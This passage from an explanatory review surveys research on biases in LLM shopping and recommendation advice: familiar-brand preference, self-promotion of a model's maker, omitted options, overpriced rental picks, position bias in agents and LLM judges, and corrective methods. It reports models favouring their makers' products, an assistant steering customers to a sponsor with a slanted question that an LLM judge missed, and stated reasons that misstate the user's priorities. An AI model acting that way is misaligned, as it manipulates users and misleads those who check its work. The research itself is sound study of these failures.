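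A well-known name helps most when the options are otherwise identical. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, gave three models lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. All ten had the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients. The models chose the real brand in all 670 trials, compared with the roughly 10% expected if they had no bias.

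In head-to-head tests, models chose an invented brand over a familiar one half the time when its rating was only about 0.075 stars higher. Claude was less easily swayed by ratings than the other models. At the smallest rating advantage tested, it chose the invented brand in 22% of trials, compared with 92% for GPT-4o mini. Choosing a familiar brand when the descriptions are identical is defensible, since a long record in the market is some evidence of quality.

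Chu and Hou supplied the list of products, so the unknown brand and its better rating were always part of the comparison. Without a supplied list, the model may leave that brand out. The better-known brand might then keep its advantage indefinitely, even if a competitor's rating only a tenth of a star higher could overturn it.

### Home country, own industry, own maker

Models also name the same options in response to quite different requests. Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, wrote 207 questions on each of ten topics, from the viewpoint of people who cared about price, quality, the environment and so on. For each topic, they found the option each model named most often and calculated the share of that model's answers that listed it among the first five. This share averaged 71% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 76% for GPT-4o and 70% for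 DeepSeek-V3. Each model included Tesla in about nine out of ten answers about electric cars.

GPT-4o and Gemini also favoured American companies and places on most topics, while DeepSeek, a Chinese model, did so less. Rienecker and colleagues compared the lists with outside rankings to see whether the American options were there on merit. The comparison is fairly convincing for universities, because only four of the top ten in a leading world ranking were American, while the models' top tens were mostly American. It is weaker for weekend trips, because the benchmark was the number of international visitors, and people often spend weekends close to home. The tests date from March 2025, so the results may not hold for current models.

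Models also often suggest AI. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested 11 models without web access on 100 questions about what to study, which career to pursue, what kind of company to start and where to invest. Each model gave five ranked suggestions per question. No question mentioned AI, yet 75% of the lists included an AI option, and its average rank when present was 1.23. Nearly every list about studies or start-ups included one, compared with 61% of those about careers and 41% of those about investments.

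Trabelsi and colleagues call this prominence rather than bias, because nobody can say how often AI ought to appear, and starting an AI company might be good advice. To test for bias, they asked the models to estimate salaries, swapping only the job titles within 495 matched pairs of jobs. An AI title raised the estimate by about 10%, whereas the real AI jobs paid only 2.7% more than their counterparts. The models therefore overvalue the AI label, at least when estimating pay. This could explain why AI tops so many lists, but the experiment doesn't show that it does.

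A model's maker has a more direct interest in the answer when a user asks which AI model to use. In *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank AI products for tasks such as coding and mathematics, then compared the rankings with benchmark results. On average, the models ranked their own makers' products 0.2 positions too high, or one extra place in every five rankings. The tendency was strongest in OpenAI's models. The effect is small and concerns where a product ranks more than whether it is included, but when only a few leading products are in contention, it could sometimes change which one comes first.

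### Lists that the model writes itself

People often ask a chatbot to suggest options and then pick the best one. The first step can influence the second in ways unrelated to the user. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for 200 names of fictional cities. They then had it choose between pairs of these names, using 50 wordings of the question and both orders of each pair.

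The names came in themed runs. Springdale was followed by Summerwind, Autumnwood and Winterfell, and elsewhere the model produced 18 place names in a row from the video game *The Sims 4*. In the comparisons, Gemini consistently favoured some themes. Names from mythology, ancient cities and *The Sims 4* tended to win, while names based on medieval trades or chess strategy tended to lose. Theme still mattered after the researchers checked for effects of list order. Their paper is less clear about whether names written earlier in the list have an advantage, because two passages suggest opposite answers.

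A similar process could affect a list of broadband plans. A model might begin with a large national provider, continue with others like it and never get to the local companies. It would then pick a winner from the themes it happened to start, and it may favour one of those as well. City names are an extreme case because no right answer exists. A model choosing between plans with clear prices has better grounds, but it still can't pick a plan that its first list left out. Blumer and colleagues note that newer models sometimes divide long lists into categories without being asked, so the habit of listing by theme may persist.

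### Do a few leaders crowd out the rest?

Researchers disagree about how concentrated recommendations are on a few brands. Many use the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when every brand gets the same number of mentions and approaches 1 when one brand among many gets them all. It equals the sum of the differences in mentions between every pair of brands, divided by the number of brands times the total number of mentions.

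Suppose four brands get 1, 2, 3 and 14 mentions. The Gini coefficient is the sum of the differences in mentions between every pair of brands, divided by the number of brands times the total number of mentions. Here that is 40 / (4 × 20), or 0.5. If the researcher also counts six competitors that got no mentions, the coefficient rises to 160 / (10 × 20), or 0.8, even though the answers are the same.

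Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, asked seven models for investment advice in thousands of scenarios and found extreme concentration. The Gini coefficient for how often products appeared averaged 0.92, and the models often favoured Apple and Microsoft. Counting every product, however rarely it appeared, pushes the coefficient up, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone named 2,961 different stocks. Equal mentions would also be an odd goal for investment advice, because a fund tracking the whole American market holds far more Apple than most other stocks.

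Żatuchin found much less concentration after putting 250 questions to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity in February 2026 and again in September, and tracking ten brands in each of five industries. The average Gini coefficient was 0.30 both times. In consulting, for instance, Deloitte appeared in 75% of the February answers, McKinsey in 73% and BCG in 70%. In every industry, mentions were spread more evenly than company size. Among software companies, the coefficient was 0.19 for recommendations and 0.81 for size, and HubSpot, with less than a tenth of Salesforce's revenue, was recommended most often.

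Żatuchin suggests that training may explain this. Developers tune models on human judgements that favour helpful, complete and even-handed answers, which rewards naming several plausible options. Patterns in the training text would have the opposite effect, favouring the brands people write about most. The study measured neither influence. A better test would compare the same model before and after tuning.

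Moderate inequality among ten chosen brands is also weak evidence about brands outside the ten. On 19 of the February questions, no tracked brand appeared in even half of the answers. On 18 of these, the most frequently named brand was one Żatuchin hadn't tracked, such as Doxy.me for telehealth. Averages across questions hide repetition in the answers to each question. On 204 of the 250 questions, at least one tracked brand appeared in 80% or more of the answers, but these brands varied by question, so the totals look fairly even.

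Żatuchin has ties to Rankfor.AI, which develops tools for tracking brands in AI answers. The first version of the study mistakenly counted "ey" inside words such as "they" as a mention of the accounting firm EY, which put the firm in 2,912 answers. The corrected figure is 437.

Pitenin's census helps reconcile the results. The coefficient was 0.67 among the 689 recommended venues, and the most popular venue received only 1.9% of all recommendations. Counting all 4,776 venues would raise the coefficient to about 0.95. In Bali, then, no small group of venues dominated the answers, but most venues were never recommended.

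### How much the list changes from run to run

The venues in an answer also vary by chance. Researchers measure the overlap between two lists with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of names the lists share divided by the number of distinct names across both. Two lists of five that share three names contain seven distinct names, so their similarity is 3/7, or 0.43. Scores range from 0 for lists with no names in common to 1 for identical lists.

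When Pitenin repeated the same question to the same assistant, the average similarity between answers ranged from 0.22 for Claude to 0.45 for Gemini. For lists of five, that is roughly two or three names in common. Pitenin limited Claude to two searches per answer to save money, which may have made it look less stable. Answers two weeks apart were about as similar as answers from the same week, so most of the variation comes from chance rather than changes in the market or the models.

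The assistants also recommended different venues from one another. Any two assistants' lists of their 20 most recommended venues had between 10 and 14 venues in common (a similarity of 0.33 to 0.54), and only eight venues appeared on all four lists. Anyone who asks one assistant once therefore gets a partly random selection.

### Getting missing options back

The most direct remedy is to give the model a list from another source. For broadband, the household could use one of the independent comparison tools that European law requires. The model would then choose from a fixed set of options that includes Cedar. The list may still be incomplete. By one rough estimate, even Pitenin's careful census covered only about half of the food businesses that appear on any list for those parts of Bali. A model can also drop good options from the list or favour one because of its position, and Chu and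 Hou's results suggest that it will usually choose a familiar name when options are otherwise equal.

Another remedy is to ask the model how it chose these plans and which ones it left out. If it replies that it covered only national providers, the household learns where else to look. But the reply is also generated text, and it may not describe how the model made the list. Blumer and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a model's written reasoning doesn't necessarily match the basis of its decision. It's safer for the household to set the rule for inclusion in advance, for example by asking for every plan of at least 100 Mbps with a contract of 18 months or less. If the household later hears of Cedar, it can tell that the list was incomplete. Even with a rule, it will miss any plan that neither it nor the model's search has found.

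Finally, the household can ask several times, preferably with different assistants, and merge the lists. If each answer has an independent one-in-five chance of including Cedar, the chance that at least one includes it is 67% with five answers and 89% with ten. The household should keep every plan that appears, because keeping only those that most answers agree on would remove the rarer ones it was looking for. Repetition helps only with options that have some chance of appearing. Craftsman, for example, was in none of the lists from the plain requests for a cordless drill, so merging them would still have left it out.

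## Better options and criteria that drop out

If a household pastes all eight broadband plans into the chat, Cedar is included in the model's input, but the model can still recommend Maple. Rented housing is a good test of how often this happens, because software can check rents, commutes and bedroom counts, and the cost of a poor choice can be measured in dollars.

### Five picks from 120 flats

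For *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, Lo (2026) wrote requests from 150 invented renters in New York. Each request gave a maximum rent, a minimum number of bedrooms, a maximum commute by public transport and the renter's main priority. With each request, a model received 120 real listings, one per line, and had to pick the best five. Forty listings met all the renter's requirements, and each of the other 80 narrowly missed one. Lo made 9,945 calls to three models (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5), and 9,601 returned usable answers.

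The models rarely broke a stated requirement. GPT-5.6 Luna, which handled most of the calls, did so in 1.8% of its picks, compared with 66.6% for random picks. Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026), in *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, also found few violations. They checked 3,129 answers about cars from seven models and confirmed that 34 ignored the requested transmission or drive type. However, they couldn't judge most of the answers because the vehicle data was patchy.

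Meeting the requirements doesn't make a flat a good choice. Lo calls a pick strictly dominated if another suitable listing in the pool is cheaper, has a shorter commute and has no fewer bedrooms. The formal definition also allows ties, so it matches the one used for Cedar and Maple. Suppose a renter needs one bedroom, at most $3,500 in rent and at most 45 minutes of travel:

| Flat | Monthly rent | Commute | Bedrooms |
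|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3,400 | 28 minutes | 1 |
| B | $2,500 | 24 minutes | 1 |
| C | $2,300 | 40 minutes | 1 |

All three flats qualify. B dominates A because it costs $900 less and is four minutes closer. C is cheaper still, but its commute is too long for it to dominate either of the others. Some renters would choose B and others C, but nothing in this table gives anyone a reason to choose A. The test shows this without ranking B against C.

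Other listings dominated 39.0% of Luna's picks, compared with 55.1% of random picks. At the median, the best listing that dominated a pick was $900 a month cheaper and 3.5 minutes closer to work. On 60 requests given to all three models, the share of dominated picks was 38% for Luna, 39% for Sol and 34% for Claude, although a call to Claude cost about 45 times as much as one to Luna.

The 39% figure doesn't measure the share of bad advice. An answer with five picks has to include runners-up, and under Lo's definition the second-cheapest flat can count as dominated by the cheapest even when the answer lists both. A dominated flat might also have advantages the data don't cover, such as more light or a better landlord. The renter loses the $900 only if they rent the dominated flat instead of a better one.

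The listings' median rent was also 1.76 times what recent movers without rent assistance pay in New York. If the loss grows with rent, a typical renter would lose less than $900.

### Asking plainly for low rent

Lo first concluded that models ignore a renter's priorities, but later withdrew that claim because it rested on comparing different renters with different budgets. A better test kept the renter and listings fixed and changed one sentence of the request. When the renter put rent first instead of commute, Luna's median recommended rent fell from $3,280 to $2,634 and the median commute rose from 13 to 25 minutes, so its recommendations did depend on the renter's stated priority.

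Even so, the rents of its picks were well above those of the cheapest suitable flats. Lo measures this with the rent gap, which is the median rent of the suitable picks minus the median rent of the five cheapest suitable listings. With rent first, the gap was $606 a month. When Lo replaced the general preference with an exact rule, to minimise rent and use commute only to break ties within $50, the gap was $611. Claude behaved similarly on a smaller sample.

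In the flight task, a price rule nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations, but the model had only two flights to compare. With 120 listings, a clear rule was not enough. The rent gap alone doesn't show that the model prefers expensive flats, because any mistake in picking the cheapest ones widens the gap. The cause could be a remaining preference for short commutes, which would be slant, or a failure to find the lowest rents in a long list. Lo's experiments don't distinguish between the two.

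### How the list affects the score

The share of dominated picks depends heavily on which listings the researcher supplies. In the three-flat example, deleting B would leave A undominated, although A would be no better. Adding flats has the opposite effect, because each new one might beat A. Of the more than 1,500 one-bedroom flats Lo collected, only eight were undominated. Lo tested the effect of the listings by giving Luna lists of different sizes with different shares of suitable flats.

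| Listings shown | Suitable listings among them | Picks dominated | Rent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | About 89 | 51.1% | $551 |
| 120 | About 60 | 48.5% | $561 |
| 120 | 40 | 39.2% | $564 |
| 60 | 30 | 28.0% | $547 |
| 60 | 20 | 17.6% | $518 |

The dominance rate tripled while the rent gap stayed within $46. One likely reason is that the gap is measured between the picks and the best few flats, and adding mediocre flats hardly changes the best few. A company could therefore track its own assistant's dominance rate on a fixed list, but comparing the rates of two assistants tested on different lists would be meaningless. The rent gap is better suited to that comparison, at least within one housing market.

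The rent gap shrinks when the list is very short. In another test, Lo removed all the unsuitable flats, gave Luna the exact rule about rent and varied only the number of candidates. The last column below shows how often five random picks would include the cheapest flat.

| Suitable flats shown | Answers that include the cheapest | Rent gap | Expected from random picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.7% | $111 | 50% |
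| 20 | 72.4% | $356 | 25% |
| 40 | 57.1% | $465 | 13% |
| 80 | 53.5% | $419 | 6% |

The task is easy with ten candidates because the model picks half of them. With 80, it still does far better than chance, but nearly half of its answers leave out the flat that most clearly fits the rule. A shopping assistant that retrieves more products to avoid missing good ones may therefore drop some of those good ones when it chooses from the larger set.

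Models also do worse with long lists in other tasks. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave models questions, some of them on medical diagnosis, with one correct answer among 5 to 160 options. Accuracy fell as the number of options grew. Longer prompts explain only part of this. Padding the prompt with irrelevant text barely changed the accuracy of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on general questions, but lowered it by up to 8.5 percentage points on diagnoses. Models also favoured options near the start of long lists.

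### Costly for every kind of renter

An omission can be expensive without favouring any group of users. Lo repeated each request with a typically white name, a typically Black name or a mention of a housing voucher, and compared the answers with those to the anonymous version. Lo found no reliable difference in 47 of 48 comparisons of the quality and cost of the picks. The exception favoured voucher holders, for whom Claude's rent gap was $27.60 a month smaller. Another 105 comparisons of the income, rents and racial make-up of the recommended neighbourhoods also showed no reliable difference. Answers changed more when the same question was asked twice than when the renter's identity was changed.

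Lo estimates that the study would probably have detected a difference of more than $350 a month in the rent gap, but not one of $50. The fixed list also kept the models from choosing where to search, and Lo cites earlier audits in which models that suggested neighbourhoods themselves did steer people by race. Still, the models in this study would have passed a fairness test that only compares groups of renters, even though they left all the groups with similarly overpriced flats.

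### Criteria the user never set

Lo's renters stated their criteria, but many users let the model choose some or all of theirs. Hallak and colleagues propose checking each stage of product advice separately, starting with the needs the user stated and the assumptions the model added, and ending with the final choice. If a parent asks for an SUV or a minivan and the model narrows this to SUVs, it excludes every minivan before the comparison starts. The resulting table could still be accurate and fair to each SUV in it.

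A model can favour whichever preference a request mentions first. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol shop in a simulated online store, with requests that named two equally important preferences, such as low weight and long battery life for a laptop. Among the products it had inspected, the model bought the one that was best on the first preference in 45 of 50 runs, and in 41 of 50 when the order was reversed. In its reasons, the model wrote that the user wanted to prioritise the first preference, though the user had never asked for that.

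A model can also underrate a criterion that the user put first. In one logged purchase from *Agentic Commerce World* (2026), a simulated marketplace, the buyer asked for the best quality for at most $140, with at least a year's warranty. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a $91 product with a quality score of 82 over a $108 product that scored 96, although both had two-year warranties. Neither product dominates the other, since the worse one is cheaper, but low price wasn't the buyer's aim. A single case can't show how common this is, but it runs opposite to Lo's result, where the models spent too much.

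### A question that picks the winner

A shopping assistant can also narrow the criteria through the question it asks. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, a slanted question helped the sponsor in this way. Each case offered two products that were strong on different features and tied on a third. The assistant asked the customer to choose between the sponsored product's strong feature and the tied one, and never mentioned the rival's strength. A separate recommender then chose a product based on the customer's answer, without knowing which one was sponsored.

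One pair of headphones from the study shows how this works. The scores below are out of 10, and the weights are those of one simulated customer. "Sound quality" is an illustrative name, added here, for the feature that the question leaves out.

| Headphones | Sound quality (68%) | Comfort (22%) | Battery life (10%) | Weighted score | Score without sound quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 6 | 7.6 | 4.6 |
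| B | 4 | 10 | 6 | 5.5 | 8.8 |

A wins comfortably with all three columns. Removing the sound column and rescaling the other two weights to add up to 100% makes B win by a wide margin, even though every score in the table is still true.

The slanted question has the same effect as removing the column. When asked whether comfort or battery life matters more, this customer truthfully answers comfort, and the recommender sensibly picks B. A customer who cared most about comfort, for whom B really is better, would give the same answer, so nobody reading the conversation could tell the two customers apart.

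Showing all the columns doesn't fully solve the problem, because most comparison tables have no weights. A reader who added the three scores would get 19 for A and 20 for B, and might choose the wrong headphones even from a complete table.

In the main test, the slanted question led the recommender to a worse product in 12 of 40 cases and to a better one in none. Checking only the final answer would have missed this. An LLM judge found the recommendation consistent with what the customer had said in all 20 of the conversations it reviewed, even though the product was clearly worse for the customer in five of them. Only a separate check of whether the question covered the main trade-off caught the slant, in all 20 conversations.

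The test's products, customers and formula for a good choice were all invented, so it can't show how real shoppers would answer, whether they would notice the missing feature or how satisfied they would be. The assistant also had explicit instructions to leave out the rival's strength, so the result doesn't show that companies or models do this on their own.

### Leaving the sums to software

Ordinary software can apply exact requirements without error. When Lo used code to remove the unsuitable flats first, violations fell to zero, but the share of dominated picks fell only from 39.0% to 34.8%. Telling the model to check every requirement itself didn't change that share. Lo therefore recommends that code also sort the options whenever the user has given a rule, and that the model handle the conversation and explain the result. The study didn't test this arrangement, but sorting by rent will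 put the cheapest flat first if the data are right.

When a model has to judge a long list itself, breaking up the task helps. Lin and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B choose within small groups and then among the winners, which raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points with 160 options. Combining answers from several shuffled versions of the list worked about as well, though both methods take more computing.

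Code can also check a finished answer for dominated options, but only on the criteria it is given. With the broadband plans, it would remove Maple. If the speed column were missing, it would also remove Willow, because Alder costs less and has an equally short contract. A household that moves huge video files would then lose the plan it needs.

Users can guard against criteria chosen to suit a favored option by setting the criteria before they or the model see the options. The best evidence for this comes from research on people. *Constructed Criteria* reports three hiring experiments in which participants redefined the job's requirements to match whatever credentials the candidate of the preferred gender had. Committing to the criteria before learning the applicant's gender eliminated the discrimination.

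The evidence for models is thinner. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write down the user's criteria before it shopped in a store whose layout favoured other products. That alone raised the share of best purchases from zero to 6.7%. A tool for checking the search and any unresolved facts before buying raised it to 66.7%, and the two together raised it to 80%. The criteria alone could hardly have helped more, because the unaided model never looked past the first of 88 pages of results. A weaker model, Qwen3.5-27B, reached only 4.2% with both aids, even on easier tasks.

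A household choosing a broadband plan may not think to compare set-up fees if it has never paid one. It could ask the model which costs and restrictions broadband plans can have before giving it any plans to compare. If another criterion turns up later, the household can apply it to every plan and see whether the winner changes.

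## How the order of options changes the result

Even if the household pastes all eight broadband plans into the chat and fixes its criteria in advance, the plans have to appear in some order. The order in which the model reads the plans may change which one it picks, and the order in which it lists them in its answer may change which one the household picks, since people tend to favour products placed first. Du and Liu (2026), in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models*, make the same distinction for software that shortlists job candidates. Recommender research has long studied users who click on whatever is at the top, but a model's own response to order is a different problem, which researchers can measure without human readers.

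Du and Liu also point out that lists often have labels, and a model may be biased toward the letter A as well as toward first place. If Cedar moves from first place and label A to fourth place and label D, either change could have caused a different verdict. To tell which, a careful tester shuffles the labels separately from the options.

### Shuffling the list

The basic test gives a model the same options in several orders and compares the rankings that come back. Suppose a model ranks four of the broadband plans twice, reading them in the opposite order the second time:

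| Rank | First reading | Reversed reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cedar | Cedar |
| 2 | Alder | Birch |
| 3 | Birch | Willow |
| 4 | Willow | Alder |

Both rankings put Cedar above the other three plans and Birch above Willow, so they agree on four of the six possible pairs. They disagree on the order of Alder and Birch, and of Alder and Willow. Kendall's tau, the usual measure of agreement between rankings, is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. Here that is (4 − 2) / 6, or 0.33. Identical rankings score 1, opposite rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings score about 0.

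Bito, Ren and He (2025), in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, ran this reversal test on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The model received some films a user had liked and ranked a list of other films for that user. Tau between the two rankings averaged 0.67 with 10 films, 0.55 with 20 and 0.47 with 30. Reversing the list therefore changed the relative order of about one pair of films in six with 10 films and more than one in four with 30.

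Some of that disagreement could be chance, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. One group of lists in the study kept a fixed order, and repeated rankings of those lists agreed at 0.90. Rankings of shuffled lists of the same length agreed at about 0.7, so order probably accounts for most of the instability. The rankings only weakly resembled the order the model had read, so it wasn't just copying its input.

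*Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026), published by the same team a year later, examines the individual pairs behind such rankings. Three smaller models each ranked lists of 25 films or books in 20 different orders. Tau averaged between 0.58 and 0.70. For a typical pair, the chance that one item beat the other varied by 39 to 54 percentage points, depending on which parts of the list they were in. These figures probably overstate the variation, because they measure the gap between the highest and lowest chances, and 20 orders leave only a few observations for each combination of positions.

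A correction called STELLA first learns a model's position bias and then adjusts for it. In the setting where the team plotted results by position, STELLA gave items in every input position a fairly even chance of reaching the top five. It also put a relevant item in the top five more often than any other method. Yet tau between its rankings was below 0.13 for every model. A lottery also gives every position an equal chance, but its results aren't stable. An audit that checks only whether the first option listed wins too often can therefore pass a system whose rankings change almost completely with each shuffle.

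### Good and bad places in a list

Position effects also follow patterns that somebody could exploit. *Ranked by Position* (Zhang, Cheng and Chen, 2026) tested a reranker, a model that sorts candidates another system has already found, by moving one film through all 25 places in a list and leaving the other 24 in the same order. For films the user showed no later interest in, the average output rank differed by 3.09 places between the best input position and the worst. The best positions were a little before the middle, and the very first and last positions did worse. In a reranker built to ignore input order, the difference was 0.06 places.

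The team then tried 50 random orders for each of 300 such films and kept the order that helped the film most. This moved 12% of the films from an average rank outside the top five to a place within it, though nothing about the films had changed. For books, the share reached 57% with one model. The books had less product information, which may have given position more influence. Models with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were no less vulnerable than much smaller ones. Exploiting this effect requires controlling the order and seeing the results, which a shop running its own assistant can do but outsiders seldom can.

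The favoured positions vary. This reranker, a version of Llama 3.2 3B with extra training on ranking, favoured the early middle. In the 2026 study by Bito and colleagues, the same model without that training favoured later positions. A household therefore can't protect itself by assuming that models always favour the first option.

### Shopping agents

When an AI agent shops on a web page, someone else has chosen the order of the products. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop called ACES to measure how much that order affects what the agent buys. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions at random, varied prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and attached tags such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick" to random products. Because the positions and tags were random, differences in sales show how each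 affected the agent's choices.

| Model | Best place | Worst place | With "Sponsored" tag | With "Overall Pick" tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column: 27% | Bottom row, first column: 3% | 8.9% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column: 37% | Bottom row, third column: 4% | 8.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column: 20% | Bottom row, second column: 6% | 7.9% | 42.6% |

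The position percentages follow from the published estimates and apply to eight identical products, each of which would be chosen 12.5% of the time if position didn't matter. The last two columns of the table show how a tag changes the chance of a model choosing a product that it would otherwise choose 10% of the time. All three models favored the top row of products, but they differed in which product columns they favored. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product up a row offset roughly a doubling of its price.

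Order and tags still affected the agents' choices when they received product data as a plain text list, so the bias didn't come from looking at a picture of a page. Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced the position bias. Also telling them to put price first made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" tag, but some position bias remained. After an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the top row instead of the bottom row.

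These models date from 2025, and newer agents have a similar weakness. In one test from *CAVEAT*, Li and colleagues moved a product from its normal place to a sponsored slot near the top of the results, and changed nothing else about the products or the request. The shop also sold a product that was better for the user. Purchases of the inferior product rose from 0 to 48 in 60 runs. When it was in its normal place, the agents opened its page in 45 of the 60 runs but never bought it, so greater visibility alone can't explain the increase.

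The slot and the sponsored label changed together, so the test can't separate their effects. In ACES, the label on its own made a product slightly less attractive, which suggests that the slot caused the effect, though the agents and shops differed. Advertising can still sway agents because, as Allouah and colleagues note, a sponsor loses a little credibility from the label but buys a better position. For two of their three models, the gain from the better row was far larger than the loss from the label.

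More reasoning helps to some extent. With all of the shop's sales tactics switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 52% of runs at low reasoning effort and 90% at high effort. At low effort, sponsored placement had the largest effect of any single tactic, cutting the rate of best purchases from 100% to 63%. A search ranking tilted towards the shop's favourites cut it to 75%. In the shop with 88 pages of results, the model never bought the best product, even at high effort.

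### A judge's preference in one number

Position bias is easiest to describe with only two options. An LLM judge reads two answers and names the better one. Statisticians have long used a paired-comparison model for such contests, and Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, apply a version with a term for order:

P(first wins) = sigmoid(quality difference + b)

The quality difference is the first answer's quality minus the second's, as assessed by the judge. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The order term b is a property of the judge, and it favours the answer shown first when it is positive and the second when it is negative.

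If the two answers are equally good, the quality difference is 0 and the judge's odds of picking either one depend only on b. A judge with b = 0 picks the first answer half the time, as it should. With b = 1 it picks the first 73% of the time, and with b = −1 only 27%.

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, October 2026) reports estimates for three judges. The judges compared summaries of news articles in both orders and could declare a tie. The paper's order term, β, counts twice in the odds of one answer beating the other, so b in the formula above equals 2β.

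| Judge | β | b | First answer wins at equal quality, ties aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.11 | −0.22 | 45% |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.57 | −1.14 | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | −4.70 | 1% |

DeepSeek's figure is consistent with no bias. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, nearly always chose the second of two equally good summaries. The estimates come from one kind of text and one prompt, so the exact numbers may not apply to broadband plans. Still, Cai and colleagues independently counted Claude Haiku 4.5 among the order-sensitive judges in their collection of 21.

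### Why close options suffer most

A fixed order effect b changes the outcome most when the quality difference is near zero, because the sigmoid curve is steepest there. The next table applies the b values of two judges as the better answer's lead increases.

| Better answer's lead | Wins without bias | GPT-4o mini: shown first / second | Claude Haiku 4.5: shown first / second |
|---|---|---|---|
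| 0 (equal) | 50% | 24% / 76% | 1% / 99% |
| 1 | 73% | 47% / 89% | 2% / over 99% |
| 3 | 95% | 87% / 98% | 15% / over 99% |

For GPT-4o mini, the gap between the two orders shrinks from 52 points to 11 or 12 as one answer's lead over the other grows. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the order effect b is so large that even a clearly better answer usually loses when it comes first.

Experiments with shopping agents mostly fit this pattern. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had 17 models choose between two products open in separate browser tabs. When the products differed in rating and price, only four models showed a reliable order effect. When the ratings were equal, 13 did, and most of them favoured the product they had viewed second. When the researchers also made the prices equal for the same pairs, the order effect grew in 14 of the 17 models. Gemini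 2.5 Pro's preference for the second product rose from 10.5 to 47.4 percentage points.

Two models were exceptions. The order effect shrank for Claude Sonnet 4 when prices became equal, and GPT-4.1 Nano chose the first product almost regardless of what it was. Thirty people also made 50 choices each between the unmatched pairs, and they showed an order effect of 4 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Nobody tested people on the matched pairs, so the study doesn't show that people would be less affected by order than the models when the choice is close.

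A bias that mainly decides close calls can still do harm. If Alder and Birch really are nearly equal, the household loses little by getting the wrong one, but a model may treat them as close because it has missed a difference, such as a set-up fee. For sellers, the effect of a bias that always favours the same position adds up over many comparisons. Position also has the most influence on the final choice from a shortlist, because the weak options have already gone and the remaining ones should be close.

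### Order inside the scoring scale

Order can also affect the result when a judge scores each option separately, because the scoring guide, or rubric, lists the possible grades in an order. It usually describes what earns a 1, a 2 and so on up to 5, and the judge picks one. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) rotated the grades so that each appeared in every position equally often. An unbiased judge would then choose each position 20% of the time.

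When grading news summaries, Google's Gemma 3 27B chose whichever grade was listed last 31% of the time and whichever was listed first 12% of the time. OpenAI's smaller open model, GPT-OSS-20B, favored the first grade, choosing it 28% of the time and the last 17% of the time. The larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria at once, the order of the criteria also affected the scores, shifting a criterion's average by 0.8 points on the five-point scale in the worst case.

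These shifts can change which answer ranks first. Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to each prompt twice, once with the grades listed in their usual order and once with scores averaged over ten orders. The top answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the data. Some of these changes may come from tie-breaking rather than bias. A single reading gives whole-number grades, so several answers can share the top grade, and averaging over ten readings would separate them. Either way, a table that rates each plan's customer service out of five is less informative than it looks.

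### What the corrections cost

Telling the model to ignore the order is the easiest correction, but it failed in ACES, and it reduced the bias among rubric grades by only about 1%. Giving the judge two worked examples, one near each end of the scale, cut the rubric bias by a third.

Asking in both orders and averaging the results works better. With two options, this takes twice as many judgments and removes the advantage of either position, but it also moves every result closer to a draw. An answer with a lead of 1 should win 73% of the time. Averaged over both orders, it wins 68% of the time with GPT-4o mini as judge and 51% with Claude Haiku 4.5. The better answer still wins more often on average, but with Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge it would take very many comparisons to detect the difference.

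Adding more judges doesn't necessarily reduce order bias. Zhang and colleagues suggest in *BayesJudge* that different judges' biases can cancel out, but all three of their judges tended to favour the second answer. Averaging their verdicts with the answers shown in only one order would still have left a bias towards the second answer.

Trying every order is impractical for long lists, since eight plans can be arranged in 40,320 ways, but a few shuffles still help. In the 2026 study by Bito and colleagues, combining three shuffled rankings raised tau for one model from 0.64 to 0.75 on films, though it took three times as many runs. In rubric grading, among the judges whose agreement with human graders improved at all, three random orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten did.

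Another method is to ask the model for the single best item, remove it from the list and ask again. In the team's 2025 study, this raised tau on the reversal test with 30 films from 0.47 to 0.69, but it needed 30 requests instead of one. On lists of ten books, it also placed slightly fewer of the user's favourites in the top five, 72% against 78%.

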